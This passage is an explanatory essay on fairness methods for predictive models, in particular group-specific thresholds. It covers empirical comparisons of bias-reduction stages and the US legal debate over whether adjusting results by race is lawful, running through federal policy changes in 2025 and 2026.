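| Housing inspections in San Jose, California | a serious safety violation | 500 | higher- and lower-income areas |
| Student support in El Salvador | dropping out of school | 10,000 | students who are old for their grade, and others |
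| Classroom fundraising on DonorsChoose | a project that fails to reach its target | 1,000 | schools with more and less poverty |

The experiments measured accuracy as precision, the share of selected people (or buildings, or projects) that turned out to have the predicted outcome. For fairness, they compared true positive rates between groups. In the Kansas programme, a group's true positive rate is the share of people the outreach would have reached among those in the group who were later booked into jail.

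The adjustment works like a group-specific threshold, but with a fixed total number of places. The analyst ranks the people in each group by score and calculates what share of the group's true cases the programme would reach at each point in the ranking. The analyst then fills places from the top of each ranking, keeping these shares equal across groups, until the places run out. With 100 places, for example, Black people might get 75 and white people 25.

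Before the adjustment, all four problems had large gaps between groups. In the Kansas programme, the true positive rate was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and the largest gap in the El Salvador programme was about 250%. The adjustment greatly reduced the gaps. Precision changed by less than one percentage point in every problem, and none of these changes was statistically significant. With only a few time periods to compare, the tests could have missed a small loss of precision, but a loss of that size would matter little to most programmes.

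Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that improving fairness reduced precision so little because places were limited. The cut-off was therefore among people with high scores, and many people just above and just below it have the outcome. Replacing a person with a 70% risk with someone from another group with a 68% risk loses only 0.02 correct selections on average. They expect larger losses when a programme has many places and the cut-off is further down the ranking, or when the model predicts much less well for one group. In the mental health data, precision stayed the same after adjustment at every list size they tried.

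### All three stages on the same problems

Rodolfa and colleagues compared adjusted models mainly with unadjusted ones. In a companion paper, *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021), the same three researchers, Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani, tested the other stages on the same four problems. Only the methods with separate thresholds for each group consistently removed the gaps, and they did so without appreciable loss of precision.

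Preprocessing gave mixed results. Deleting the protected attribute narrowed the gap somewhat in the two education problems, made no difference in the housing inspection problem and made the mental health model slightly less fair. Lamba and colleagues also tried six ways of resampling the training data. Many of these helped in the education problems, but none produced a fair model in the other two, and there was no way to tell in advance which would work for a given problem.

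The in-processing method, by Zafar and colleagues, narrowed the gaps only slightly in three problems and widened them in the El Salvador data. Lamba and colleagues warn against judging in-processing in general by these results. The method equalizes error rates around a threshold of about 0.5, but a programme with 500 places has to use a much higher threshold, where the method's fairness constraint doesn't apply. They left out methods that output only a yes or no, such as Agarwal and colleagues' reduction, because a programme would have to pick at random among everyone with a positive prediction.

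Another method was to choose the fairest model from a large set of ordinary ones, with no adjustment. On DonorsChoose, removing the gap this way meant losing nearly half of the precision. In the mental health data, a gap of 27% remained even after a large loss of precision.

Adding thresholds to a preprocessing or in-processing method made the results fairer, but no more accurate than thresholds alone. Lamba and colleagues did not unprocess the competing models, so the comparison doesn't fully separate each method from its underlying model. But the thresholds left the smallest fairness gaps without losing precision, so differences in gap size cannot explain the result.

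### Small groups

The theoretical guarantee for post-processing is weakest for small groups. MEPS, the smallest dataset in Cruz and Hardt's study, had 23,380 training records and the widest margins of error. Thresholds still matched or beat every other method on MEPS, but the wide margins make this weaker evidence than the census results. Cruz and Hardt also acknowledge that scores from smaller datasets may be further from the true probabilities.

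Rodolfa and colleagues examined the effect of group size in the mental health data, about 11% of which covered Hispanic people. The adjusted results for Hispanic people varied more over time than those for Black people, but thresholds on one shared model still narrowed the gap at every list size. Picking the best model separately for each group, which in theory could suit each group better, did worse for Hispanic people than using the shared model, especially when the programme had few places.

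The likely reason is that a model can look good on a small group by luck. The analyst then overestimates how many true cases it will find there and gives the group too few places. To check this, Rodolfa and colleagues resampled the data so that the Hispanic share ranged from 5% to 38%. Separate models performed as well as the shared one only when the share exceeded about 20%.

Training a separate model for each group on only that group's data carried a similar risk. On the housing problem, which had only 4,593 buildings, Lamba and colleagues found that this approach lost considerable precision and pushed the gap in the opposite direction.

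### Data that change after deployment

A threshold that equalizes error rates on last year's records may not do so next year. Cruz and Hardt's census records all come from 2018, so their main tests cannot show how well thresholds keep error rates equal over time. For the medical survey, they tested on a later panel of respondents, but the gap was short.

To account for change over time, Rodolfa and colleagues trained each model on one period, set the adjustment on the next and tested it on a third, repeating this for several sets of periods. In the Kansas programme, the true positive rate before the adjustment was between 40% and 100% higher for white people than for Black people, depending on the period. Afterwards, the two rates were close to equal in every period.

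The experiments carried forward the number of places for each group instead of the threshold. If everyone's scores rise the next year, the old threshold selects too many people, but a fixed number of places still fits the budget. That number can also become outdated if one group's share of the people in need changes. The tests covered only a few years of ordinary change, and a sudden shock, such as a recession or a new admissions policy, might have a larger effect.

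Some fairness-trained models produced better scores, and Cruz and Hardt suggest a possible reason that they did not test. They cite research linking common fairness requirements to methods that help a model cope with changed conditions.

### Images, text and language models

Cruz and Hardt and Defrance and colleagues tested the methods only on tabular data, and Cruz and Hardt left images and text for future work. Their results therefore do not show whether adjusting thresholds would match every other method for a model that reads medical scans or student essays.

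Anyone with access to the training process can test this by repeating Cruz and Hardt's procedure, which is to train both ordinary and fairness-trained models, unprocess them all, and check whether thresholds on the most accurate one still match the rest. A college that buys its predictions can measure how well the scores match outcomes in each group, but it cannot test whether a differently trained model would have done better.

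## The legal case against changing results by group

In the experiments, group-specific thresholds worked well because they used each person's group at the time of the decision. When the groups are races, American courts are more likely to forbid that step than any other.

Of the two students who score 0.4, only the one in B gets a positive prediction, because the threshold is 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B. If A and B are racial groups, the student in A can correctly object that they would have gotten a positive prediction if they were in B, and the college cannot point to anything else in the file that explains the difference.

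Lowering B's threshold by 0.1 has the same effect on every student as adding 0.1 to each score in B and keeping a single threshold. The college might reply that it is only moving a cut-off and scores everyone the same way, but any group-specific threshold is equivalent to a bonus for one race.

The college might also say that it means well, because it wants future graduates in B to have the same chance as those in A. The strongest form of the objection is that even if this is true, it doesn't matter. In *Adarand Constructors v. Peña* (1995), the Supreme Court held that courts must apply strict scrutiny to every racial classification a government makes, including those meant to help minorities. Under this standard, which few policies meet, the government must show that it has a compelling interest and that its use of race is narrowly tailored, meaning that it goes no further than the interest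 requires.

The Court applied this test to schools in 2007, in *Parents Involved in Community Schools v. Seattle School District No. 1*. When a Seattle high school had more applicants than places, the district used race as a tiebreaker if the school's white and nonwhite shares differed from the district's by more than ten percentage points. The Court struck down the tiebreaker even though it could favour either group and was meant to integrate schools. *Affirmative Algorithms* (Ho and Xiang, 2020), a law essay about fairness methods, cites the case as evidence that courts no longer distinguish well-meant classifications from hostile ones.

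Statistical support does not make a classification lawful either. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), Oklahoma defended a higher drinking age for men by showing that police had arrested 2% of young men for drunk driving and only 0.18% of young women. The Court struck down the law, although it judges classifications by sex less strictly than those by race. In two cases about employers' pension plans, it also ruled that women's longer average lives did not justify charging them more or paying them less. The two students have the same chance of graduating, so there is not even a statistical reason to treat them differently.

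### Which law applies to whom

Several laws restrict decisions based on group membership, and an institution's position depends on which of them cover it.

| Law | Whom it covers | Protected groups |
|---|---|---|
| Equal Protection Clause of the Constitution | governments, including public schools and colleges | race and sex, among others |
| Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 | recipients of federal funds, including most private colleges | race, colour and national origin |
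| Title VII of the same Act | employers | race, colour, religion, sex and national origin |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | lenders | race and sex, among others |

Since *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978), the Supreme Court has read Title VI as banning the racial classifications that the Equal Protection Clause would ban if a government made them. A private college that takes federal money therefore faces the same test as a public one.

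The racial objection applies to only some uses of post-processing. Of the four public programmes that Rodolfa and colleagues studied, only the mental health programme in Kansas adjusted results by race. Two of the others adjusted them by income or poverty. Courts do not apply strict scrutiny to classifications of that kind, so a government could defend those adjustments much more easily.

### Race norming and the 1991 ban

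The closest historical precedent for group-specific thresholds comes from employment. When the US Employment Service referred job seekers to employers in the 1980s, it ranked their aptitude test scores within their own racial group and reported the ranks instead of the raw scores. Critics called this race norming. Among the two hundred students, a score of 0.4 is at about the 20th percentile of A and the 55th percentile of B, so an employer who saw only the ranks would prefer a student in B to a student in A with the same score. Feldman and colleagues' repair method also begins by ranking people within their own group.

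The service's supporters made an argument similar to the one for equal opportunity. An imperfect test wrongly rejects some people who would do the job well, and does so more often in the group with lower scores. A National Research Council committee accepted this reasoning in 1989 and recommended that the service keep adjusting scores.

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 amended Title VII to forbid employers to adjust the scores of employment tests, "use different cutoff scores for" them, or "otherwise alter the results of" them on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Using different cutoff scores for different groups is almost exactly what the usual form of post-processing does.

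The ban makes no exception for good reasons. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (Bent, 2020) gives the example of an imaginary city that promotes firefighters based on a written test and a field test. Suppose the city finds that the written test predicts success well for white candidates and badly for others, and that the field test does the reverse. Weighting the tests differently for each group would make the city's predictions more accurate, but it would still break the law.

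Federal appeals courts have applied the ban in similar cases. In 2001, in a case about Chicago firefighters, one court said that race norming would include changing scores so that every racial group had the same average, or adding ten points to every Black candidate's score. In 2006 another court ruled that Shreveport, Louisiana, had in effect used different cut-offs when it separated civil service exam scores by race and sex. Courts have been more tolerant of physical tests. In 2016 an appeals court accepted that a fitness test could require 30 push-ups from men and 14 from women, because it considered this an equal burden for people with different physiology.

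An employer who sets different thresholds by race on a hiring test therefore has almost no defence. One possible reply, which Bent raises as a question, is that a machine-learning model may not count as an "employment related test". The ban applies to selecting or referring people for jobs and promotions, not to a college's prediction about who will graduate, so the case against post-processing in education has to rely on the Constitution and Title VI.

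### Michigan's points

*Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), which ended the University of Michigan's admissions points system, is the main precedent there. The system automatically gave members of underrepresented minorities 20 points on a 150-point scale. The Supreme Court accepted that a diverse student body could be a compelling interest, but it held that the points violated the Equal Protection Clause and Title VI. They were not narrowly tailored to that interest because the university gave everyone in the group the same bonus without considering them individually.

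On the same day, in *Grutter v. Bollinger*, the Court upheld the admissions policy at Michigan's law school, where officers considered race along with everything else in an applicant's file and gave it no fixed value. A college could use race if it did so flexibly and without a formula.

A model cannot meet that condition, because a group-specific threshold gives every member of a group the same, exactly measurable advantage. In the example, that advantage is a tenth of the scale, and Michigan's bonus was about 13% of its scale. Ho and Xiang make the same comparison using a graph of group thresholds for credit scores. If the axis showed an admissions score like Michigan's instead, they write, the method would be "functionally indistinguishable from affirmative action".

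A possible defence is that race is only one of many inputs to a model, as it was in the law school's review. Ho and Xiang think a court would be very unlikely to accept this, because Michigan's points system also counted grades, test scores, essays, leadership and family ties to the university. Having an official review the model's output would probably not help either, since the official could restore the balance between groups only by privately adjusting for race. Ho and Xiang say that *Gratz* and *Grutter* could create a right to a human decision, which would rule out all automated corrections.

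### New Haven's discarded test

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court went further in one respect, because the employer had not treated any candidate differently by race. New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam and would have promoted no Black firefighters if it had used the results. The city feared a lawsuit over the test's disparate impact, so it threw out the results and promoted nobody. Firefighters who had done well sued.

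The Court ruled for the plaintiffs under Title VII, without deciding whether the city had also violated the Constitution. It held that New Haven had made an employment decision because of race, which is disparate treatment. To justify that decision, the city needed a strong basis in evidence that using the test would have made it liable for disparate impact, and a racial disparity in the results was not enough.

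The reasoning could extend to corrections that look neutral. Suppose an employer used its model to score the two hundred students as job applicants, saw that 70 people in A and 30 in B had passed, and lowered the threshold to 0.4 for everyone. All applicants would face the same rule, but the employer would have changed the results because of their racial pattern, as New Haven did.

Some lawyers conclude from *Ricci* that an institution may not correct an algorithm once it is in use. Ho and Xiang disagree. New Haven's firefighters had spent months and considerable money preparing for the exam, while applicants scored by a model usually have no comparable stake in one version of it. The Court also did not object to the steps the test's designers took in advance, including oversampling minority firefighters when they studied what the job involved.

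A college can set its post-processing thresholds using past students' records, before any new applicant has a result to lose, so the distinction between designing a test and discarding its results doesn't necessarily favour preprocessing. *Ricci* is then a weaker objection than *Gratz*, which applies to any rule that differs by race, no matter when the college adopted it.

### The end of race-conscious admissions

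In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (*SFFA*, 2023), the Supreme Court struck down the kind of flexible review that *Grutter* had allowed. Harvard and the University of North Carolina both read applicants' whole files and treated race as one factor that could help them. The Court held that North Carolina's programme violated the Equal Protection Clause and that Harvard's violated Title VI under the same standard.

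The majority found the universities' aims, such as training future leaders, too vague for a court to measure, and their racial categories imprecise. It also found that the programmes relied on racial stereotypes and had no end date. Finally, it found that race counted against some applicants, because a college with a fixed number of places cannot help one applicant without harming another.

Some of these complaints don't apply well to post-processing. The aim of equalized odds is easy to measure, and an institution could stop the adjustment as soon as the gap closed. But the complaint about harm applies well, because equalizing error rates exactly among the two hundred students means rejecting, by lottery, about three members of A who would have passed under the single threshold. Demographic parity also requires equal selection rates whatever the outcomes, and the Court has repeatedly called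 racial balancing for its own sake unconstitutional.

The Court allowed universities to consider what applicants write about how race has affected their own lives, if they judge each person as an individual. A college that applies one threshold to an entire racial group does not meet that condition.

*SFFA* concerned admissions. Neither it nor the earlier cases decided whether a college may adjust a prediction it uses for another purpose, and the Supreme Court has not yet ruled on a fairness correction to a machine-learning model. The argument against post-processing rests on its resemblance to practices the Court has already rejected. Pauline Kim, Deborah Hellman and Bent, all law professors, dispute how close that resemblance is.

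### A defence from government contracting

In an essay published three years before *SFFA*, Ho and Xiang expected courts to treat most fairness methods as affirmative action, including some that do not explicitly use race when making decisions. A court may still find a racial purpose if a model's designers use race in training or choose features because they stand in for race. Ho and Xiang considered such methods less risky than explicit thresholds, but not safe. Avoiding post-processing would therefore reduce a college's legal risk without removing it.

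They also pointed out a contradiction in the rules. Narrow tailoring is supposed to mean using race no more than necessary, but group-blind methods are usually less accurate for the same gap between groups. An institution that avoids using race explicitly therefore ends up with a rule that serves its own goals less well.

One proposal is to defend fairness corrections with the case law on government contracts. In those cases, the Supreme Court has allowed explicit, numerical preferences if the government has a strong basis in evidence that they are needed to remedy discrimination in which it played a part. Governments usually gather this evidence in disparity studies, which compare the share of qualified firms that minorities own with the share of contracts those firms win. Some programmes let a minority-owned firm win with a somewhat higher bid, which works like a group-specific threshold.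 A federal appeals court struck down a Defense Department programme of this type in 2008 because the studies were weak, but it did not rule out price adjustments in general.

Ho and Xiang apply this to Michigan. Suppose the university had found that its preference for the children of alumni set minority applicants back by 20 points on average. It could then have offered evidence for a 20-point bonus, a remedy equal in size to the harm. They argue that engineers could also use this approach to decide how large a correction should be, which the mathematics of fairness does not determine.

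To meet this test in the example of the two hundred students, the college would need evidence that its own discrimination had lowered B's scores by about 0.1 to justify a threshold of 0.4 for B. The gap in true positive rates is not evidence of that, because it arises even though the scores are right on average in both groups. Equalized odds bases the size of the correction on the size of the gap, whatever caused it, while the contracting cases require the institution to show what it did wrong.

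Ho and Xiang acknowledge that this would leave many disparities without a remedy. An agency that trains a hiring model on a technology company's records may reproduce the company's bias without being responsible for it. Colleges that buy prediction systems trained on other colleges' students would be in the same position. An institution with no record of discrimination might also be unable to act on bias that its developers can foresee in a new model. Ho and Xiang warn that the courts might tighten the standards set in the contracting cases.

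The defence has survived *SFFA* in principle, because the Court still allows an institution to use race to remedy specific, identified discrimination that broke the law, if the remedy is narrowly tailored. The Trump administration accepts this too. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations* (2025) states that the Equal Protection Clause "permits in limited circumstances, but does not mandate" such remedies.

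In practice, the defence is now much weaker. Preferences for the children of alumni are lawful in most places, so Ho and Xiang's Michigan example would probably fail the requirement that the past discrimination was illegal. Lower courts have also relied on *SFFA* to rule against contracting programmes. In 2023 a federal judge in Tennessee stopped the Small Business Administration from presuming that members of certain racial groups were socially disadvantaged, partly because the government had relied on national disparities and could not identify specific discrimination that the presumption would remedy. In 2024 a judge in Texas ruled against a similar presumption at the Minority Business Development Agency.

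To defend its thresholds this way, a college would also have to compile a detailed record of its own illegal discrimination, and the people it had harmed could use that record to sue.

### Federal policy since 2025

The cases so far concern the legal risk of adjusting results by race. Until recently, colleges also ran a risk if they left a large gap alone. Title VI itself forbids only intentional discrimination, but since 1964 federal regulations had also barred recipients of federal funds from using methods with a discriminatory effect. A model that passed 70 students in A and 30 in B could have led to a federal investigation even if nobody intended the difference.

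In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that private individuals could not sue to enforce these regulations. Since then, only federal agencies have been able to enforce them against a college, and the agencies have now largely stopped.

In April 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) argues that institutions worried about unequal outcomes will adopt race-based policies to rebalance them. The order told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and the attorney general to begin repealing the Title VI regulations. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order* objects that the order misunderstands the law and pushes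 agencies to drop pending cases and ask courts to lift existing settlements.

The Justice Department changed its own regulations in December 2025 without first inviting public comment. It removed the ban on methods with a discriminatory effect and a 1973 provision on affirmative action. That provision had required recipients to take affirmative action to overcome their own past discrimination. It had also allowed them to act where they had not discriminated, if other conditions had limited a group's participation. A college could once have cited this second part to support adjusting a model's results. The department now considers that part to have long been unlawful because it did not require a compelling interest or narrow tailoring.

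The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Rescinding Portions of Department of Commerce Title VI Regulations* made similar changes, and the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) removed disparate impact from its rules in June.

The change that matters most to schools and colleges came in July, when the U.S. Department of Education's *Rescinding Portions of the Department of Education Title VI Regulations* (2026) took effect on publication. According to the department's announcement, the old provisions had allowed demographic data alone to establish a violation, which in effect forced schools to consider race. Mitropoulos and Hildonen (2026) note in *Disparate-impact enforcement under Title VI eliminated* that the department's civil rights office will now pursue only claims of intentional discrimination. They expected opponents to challenge the rule in court.

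Federal officials would therefore no longer treat the single threshold, with its 70 and 30 passes, as a violation in itself, but they would very probably treat thresholds of 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B as intentional discrimination. In a dispute with the federal government, a college is now safer leaving the gap in place than using race to correct it.

### The Education Department's letters

In a February 2025 letter to schools and colleges, quoted by Higher Ed Dive, the Education Department described treating students differently by race as illegal when the goal was diversity, racial balancing, social justice or equity. The department read *SFFA* as applying well beyond admissions. In April it required state education agencies to certify that they complied, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Education Department's DEI Certification Requirement for Schools* (2026).

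In questions and answers about the letter, the U.S. Department of Education defined racial classifications and preferences as policies "motivated by racial considerations". That definition depends on motive, so it could cover a group-blind model whose designers had reweighed the training records to narrow a racial gap. The department added that the document did not have the force of law.

The American Federation of Teachers and the American Sociological Association sued over the letter, and in August 2025 Stephanie Gallagher, a federal judge in Maryland, struck down both it and the certification demand. The department had argued that it was only restating existing law, but Gallagher found that it had changed its position without admitting it, Courthouse News reported. The government dropped its appeal in January 2026, leaving her ruling in place.

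This was a narrow victory for schools. Gallagher relied on the First Amendment and on the procedures agencies must follow, according to Newsday, so her decision does not support group-specific thresholds. A department spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the department would keep interpreting Title VI the same way without the letter.

In August 2026 the department sent a letter about school discipline that is closer to the issue of post-processing. Schools may enforce neutral rules even if the results differ by race, but "they may not alter disciplinary decisions because of those racial outcomes", as F3 Law (2026) summarizes the letter. A school that used a model to predict misconduct and then moved the model's cut-off for Black students to equalize error rates would be doing what the department forbids.

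It is less clear whether an institution may measure the gap. Education Week (2026) reported that the August letter also called it a violation of federal law to consider data on the racially disparate impact of discipline policies. Yet the Justice Department kept its requirement that recipients have racial data available, and said such data can still help prove intentional discrimination. The law firm Pillsbury noticed a similar tension with guidance from July 2025, in which the attorney general recommended that recipients check the racial impact of neutral criteria. A college that audits its model's error rates by race without changing anyone's result is probably at less legal risk than one that adjusts results, but the department's position on discipline makes the legality of even an audit less certain.

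The Internal Revenue Service has since proposed to end the tax-exempt status of private schools that give racial minorities preference in admissions, scholarships or programmes, according to Klein's September report, *Trump Extends Anti-DEI Push to Private Schools, Eyeing Their Tax-Exempt Status* (2026). The change could affect schools that take no federal funds and so fall outside Title VI. In November the Education and Justice Departments withdrew seven older civil rights documents, including advice to colleges on race-conscious admissions, according to The EDU Ledger's *Justice, Education Departments Withdraw Seven Civil Rights Guidance Documents* (2026).

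These actions bind federal agencies, and a later administration could reverse them, though it could not reverse *SFFA*. Mitropoulos and Hildonen point out that state civil rights laws and Title VII still apply. In a state that recognizes disparate impact in education, a college could face a state claim for using a single threshold and a federal claim for correcting it. Employers face a similar conflict under Title VII alone, because in 1991 Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into the statute and, in the same Act, banned different cut-offs by race. An employer whose test produces a large racial gap can replace the test before using it, but cannot keep it and adjust the scores.

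## The legal case that correcting errors is not preference

Courts apply strict scrutiny only after finding that an institution has classified people by race. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), Pauline Kim argues that other writers on fairness methods skip this step. Ho and Xiang, like Bent, assume that a race-aware method discriminates and then look for a way to justify it. Kim would first ask whether the method discriminates against anyone, because if it doesn't, the institution has nothing to justify.

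The order matters because an employer who expects strict scrutiny after any adjustment to a model may decide not to look for bias at all. Xiang (2022) notes that most methods for reducing bias use protected traits or proxies for them, so a ban on every use of race would rule out most of these methods.

### Awareness of race and classification by race

American law lets institutions know people's race and act on that knowledge in many ways, as long as they do not sort individuals by it. When plaintiffs sued to stop the census from asking about race, a federal court distinguished between collecting the information and using it to classify people. In *Duffy v. Wolle*, an employer advertised a job nationally to attract a more diverse pool, and a man who wanted the job lost it to a woman. An appeals court held that having to compete against more qualified applicants was not a harm the law recognizes.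 The Texas legislature adopted its top-tenth admissions rule to make the public university more racially diverse, and the Supreme Court did not object to it in 2016.

Kim's other premise is that a model's predictions depend on choices its developers make. Choosing a different outcome to predict, different data or a different type of model changes the predictions for some people. Chance can change them too. The computer scientists Emily Black and Matt Fredrickson found that removing one person from the training data changed other people's results surprisingly often. Kim concludes that no single model is the correct one, so a rejected applicant can't claim a right to the result that a particular model would have given.

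On this basis, Kim considers some corrections clearly lawful, such as discarding biased performance reviews or choosing a better outcome to predict. The physician Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a health care algorithm that directed extra help to patients with high predicted medical spending. Black patients used less care than equally sick white patients, so they had to be sicker to get the same score. Predicting chronic illness instead of spending greatly reduced the disparity and was about as accurate. The change was race-conscious, but it did not base any decision about a patient on race.

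Kim thinks adjusting scores to give each group a proportional share of positive predictions is probably unlawful because it resembles a quota. Kim places automated fairness constraints and models that use race as an input between this method and those more likely to be lawful.

Kim wrote while *SFFA* was pending and expected a ruling limited to higher education. The Court did not hold that mere awareness of race triggers strict scrutiny, so Kim's main distinction survived. *SFFA* did more to weaken the idea that an applicant whose chances fall has lost nothing, because the Court reasoned that helping some applicants for a limited number of places necessarily disadvantages others.

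### Using race to predict more accurately

In a footnote in *Bakke*, Justice Lewis Powell wrote that if a university considers race only to cure established inaccuracies in predicting academic performance, "it might be argued that there is no ...". Kim points out that lawyers have largely overlooked this remark. It was not a holding, but it is the closest the Court's opinions come to the idea that correcting a prediction is different from favouring a group.

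*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman 2020) argues that the law is less of a barrier than many developers assume, and that this mistake keeps them from making algorithms as fair and accurate as possible. Hellman distinguishes using different thresholds from using different "tracks" within an algorithm, which can let race affect how much weight the model gives to other facts. Kim takes an example from Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who suggest that stable housing might predict reoffending less well for minority defendants than for white ones. A model without race as an input must give housing the same weight for everyone, so it would then overstate the risk for minority defendants without stable homes. Including race can avoid this error.

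This argument can also support group-specific thresholds, but only when the score is wrong for one group. Suppose 18 of the 30 students in B with a score of 0.4 graduated, instead of 12. Lowering B's threshold to 0.4 would then correct 18 predictions and make 12 others wrong, raising overall accuracy from 67% to 70%. In the original example, the same change lowered accuracy from 70% to 67% because the scores were already right on average in both groups.

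Powell's footnote therefore might help a college whose model underestimates group B, but not one that moves the threshold only to equalize error rates. A college can tell which case applies by comparing the groups' graduation rates at each score.

Greater accuracy may still not make a correction lawful, as *Craig v. Boren* and the 1991 ban on different test cut-offs show. *SFFA* did not address the use of race to improve accuracy, but its criticism of racial stereotypes could extend to a model that weighs the same fact differently depending on a person's race.

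### Lawful affirmative action in employment

Unlike Kim, Bent accepts that training a model under a racial fairness constraint is disparate treatment on its face, because a person has told the computer to take race into account. Bent argues that employers can defend it as voluntary affirmative action, which the Supreme Court has allowed under Title VII.

The leading case is *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979). Kaiser Aluminum had a training programme that reserved half its places for Black workers until their share of skilled jobs at the plant, then 1.83%, roughly matched their 39% share of the local workforce. The Court upheld the plan. Under *Weber* and a 1987 sex discrimination case, *Johnson v. Transportation Agency*, such a plan must correct an obvious imbalance in traditionally segregated jobs, must not needlessly harm other workers, and must be temporary if it reserves a set number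 of places.

Bent thinks most fairness constraints would meet the last two conditions, because race is only one part of the calculation and nobody is shut out. The first is harder to meet, because an employer may have no existing imbalance, only test results showing that an unconstrained model would create one. Bent proposes that courts accept such evidence, and cites Equal Employment Opportunity Commission regulations that let employers act on the likely effects of a practice they are still considering.

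If the 1991 ban on different cut-offs applied, it would invalidate even a valid plan. Bent argues it doesn't apply to most models, because Congress wrote "employment related tests" in the ban and used the broader term "employment practice" elsewhere in the same law. The debate in 1991 was about aptitude tests. On Bent's reading, an employer with a valid plan could require a grade average of 3.0 from white applicants and 2.75 from minority applicants, because grades are not a test. Kim also thinks a model that uses information from résumés might fall outside the ban, unlike one that scores answers to set tasks.

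*SFFA* did not overrule *Weber* and *Johnson*, because those cases interpret Title VII and *SFFA* concerned the Constitution and Title VI. But it removed much of the support for Bent's separate constitutional argument, which compared fairness constraints to the flexible review in *Grutter*. A private employer can still use Bent's main defence, but a public employer must also satisfy the Constitution. The defence does not apply to a college's decisions about which students to admit or flag for support, since Title VII covers only employment.

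### Neutral rules with a racial goal

Bent also suggests a model that is never given race data. Developers would train it so that an applicant's prediction barely changed if the neighbourhood in their file were switched from a poor, mostly minority one to a wealthy, mostly white one. The model would be formally neutral, but its purpose would be to reduce a racial gap.

It is disputed whether that purpose makes a neutral rule unlawful. A university that rejected applicants from certain zip codes to keep Black students out would break the law. The Court also treats racial benefits like racial burdens, which may imply that a university can't admit students by class rank to enrol more Black students. Justice Elena Kagan raised this problem during the *SFFA* argument.

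In *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means*, written after *SFFA*, Hellman replies that this reasoning wrongly combines two separate rules. One forbids treating people differently by race, whatever the reason, and the other forbids governments from acting with the intent to harm a group. A neutral policy meant to increase diversity violates neither. The paper is about admissions policies, but its reasoning would also protect a group-blind model trained to narrow a gap.

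The *SFFA* majority did not decide the issue. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that governments may still act against the effects of past discrimination in ways that don't classify by race. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted that Harvard could nearly reproduce its racial mix by giving poorer applicants a modest advantage and ending preferences for the children of donors, alumni and faculty.

Lower courts have so far upheld race-neutral rules. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld a new admissions policy at Thomas Jefferson High School, a selective public school in Virginia, although opponents said its aim was racial balance. One judge wrote that courts had spent decades telling schools to try neutral methods first and could not now presume those methods unconstitutional. The Supreme Court declined to review that decision in February 2024 and a similar ruling about Boston's selective schools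 in December 2024, but these refusals set no precedent. By contrast, the Justice Department's July 2025 guidance treats neutral criteria as unlawful proxies if an institution chooses them for their racial effect.

### Designing a test and changing its results

In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court allowed employers to consider race while designing a test, but not to throw out the results for racial reasons without strong evidence that using them would be illegal. Kim, like Ho and Xiang, reads the case as protecting firefighters who had studied for an announced exam. On that reading, an institution may revise or abandon a biased model for future applicants, because they have no claim to be scored by the old one.

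Bent agrees that an employer may drop a biased model. Before giving a two-part exam, it may also change the weight of each part for everyone, even if it does so to narrow a racial gap. But Bent sees repairing a model with an instruction that uses race as different, because that instruction will cause some people to be rejected. Good intentions did not protect New Haven in *Ricci*, and Bent thinks this employer would still need a defence despite its own.

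A federal appeals court made a similar distinction in *United States v. Brennan* (2011). It said that procedures an employer adopts in advance to promote equal opportunity may count as affirmative action, but that changing results afterwards must meet *Ricci*'s stricter test. This distinction depends on whether people already have results, so it does not separate group thresholds set in advance from reweighing.

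### Four ways of using race

The argument that the stage matters depends on who uses race, when they use it, and whether anyone can show that it changed their result.

| Act | Who uses group membership, and when | Whose results change |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting more data on B | the developer, before training | unpredictable, and may include students in both groups |
| Reweighing, with the group as an input | the developer in training, and the model for each new student | the 30 students in B with a score of 0.4 pass |
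| Reweighing, with the old score as the only input | the developer, in training | nobody's |
| Training under a constraint | the developer in training, and also the model if the group is an input | students near the cut-off, or students who resemble one group if the model is group-blind |
| Group thresholds of 0.5 and 0.4 | the college, for each new student | the 30 students in B with a score of 0.4 pass |

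Collecting more data is the safest of these. Kim compares it to recruiting more widely, and notes that the Court seemed to approve when New Haven's test designers oversampled minority firefighters. Kim also cites Hellman's view that collecting racial information is not disparate treatment, because its effects on any individual are too remote. Retraining the model without the extra records might change an individual's prediction, but better data can lower the scores of students in B as well as raise them, and the model applies the same rule to everyone.

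Reweighing is harder to defend as a way of fixing the data. Kim approves of oversampling a group that has too few records, but Kamiran and Calders's weights also depend on the outcome. Their method gives B's graduates more weight and its dropouts less, even if every record is correct. Ignacio Cofone, a law professor whom Kim cites, argues that preprocessing is lawful if the finished model doesn't use the protected trait. In the example, the reweighed model that met this condition changed nobody's result, and the reweighed model that used the group label made the same decisions as separate thresholds for each group.

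Bent thinks a rejected applicant could prove the effect of a training constraint precisely. After obtaining the code and data in a lawsuit, the applicant's experts could delete the fairness instruction, rerun the program and see whose results changed. Kim objects that the rerun produces only one of many models the firm might have built, so it shows a change in the applicant's chances, not that considering race caused the rejection. This objection is strong if the developer planned for fairness from the start and could have made many other choices. It is weaker if the experts keep the data, settings and random draws the same, because only the deleted instruction then differs.

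With group thresholds, the college has each student's original score, so it can list the 30 whose results changed without reconstructing anything. Kim's argument that there is no correct model to compare against does little to defend post-processing, which starts from a finished model that the institution would otherwise have used. Kim rejects a blanket ban on using race when making predictions, but expects courts to scrutinize models that use it mechanically to reach numerical goals.

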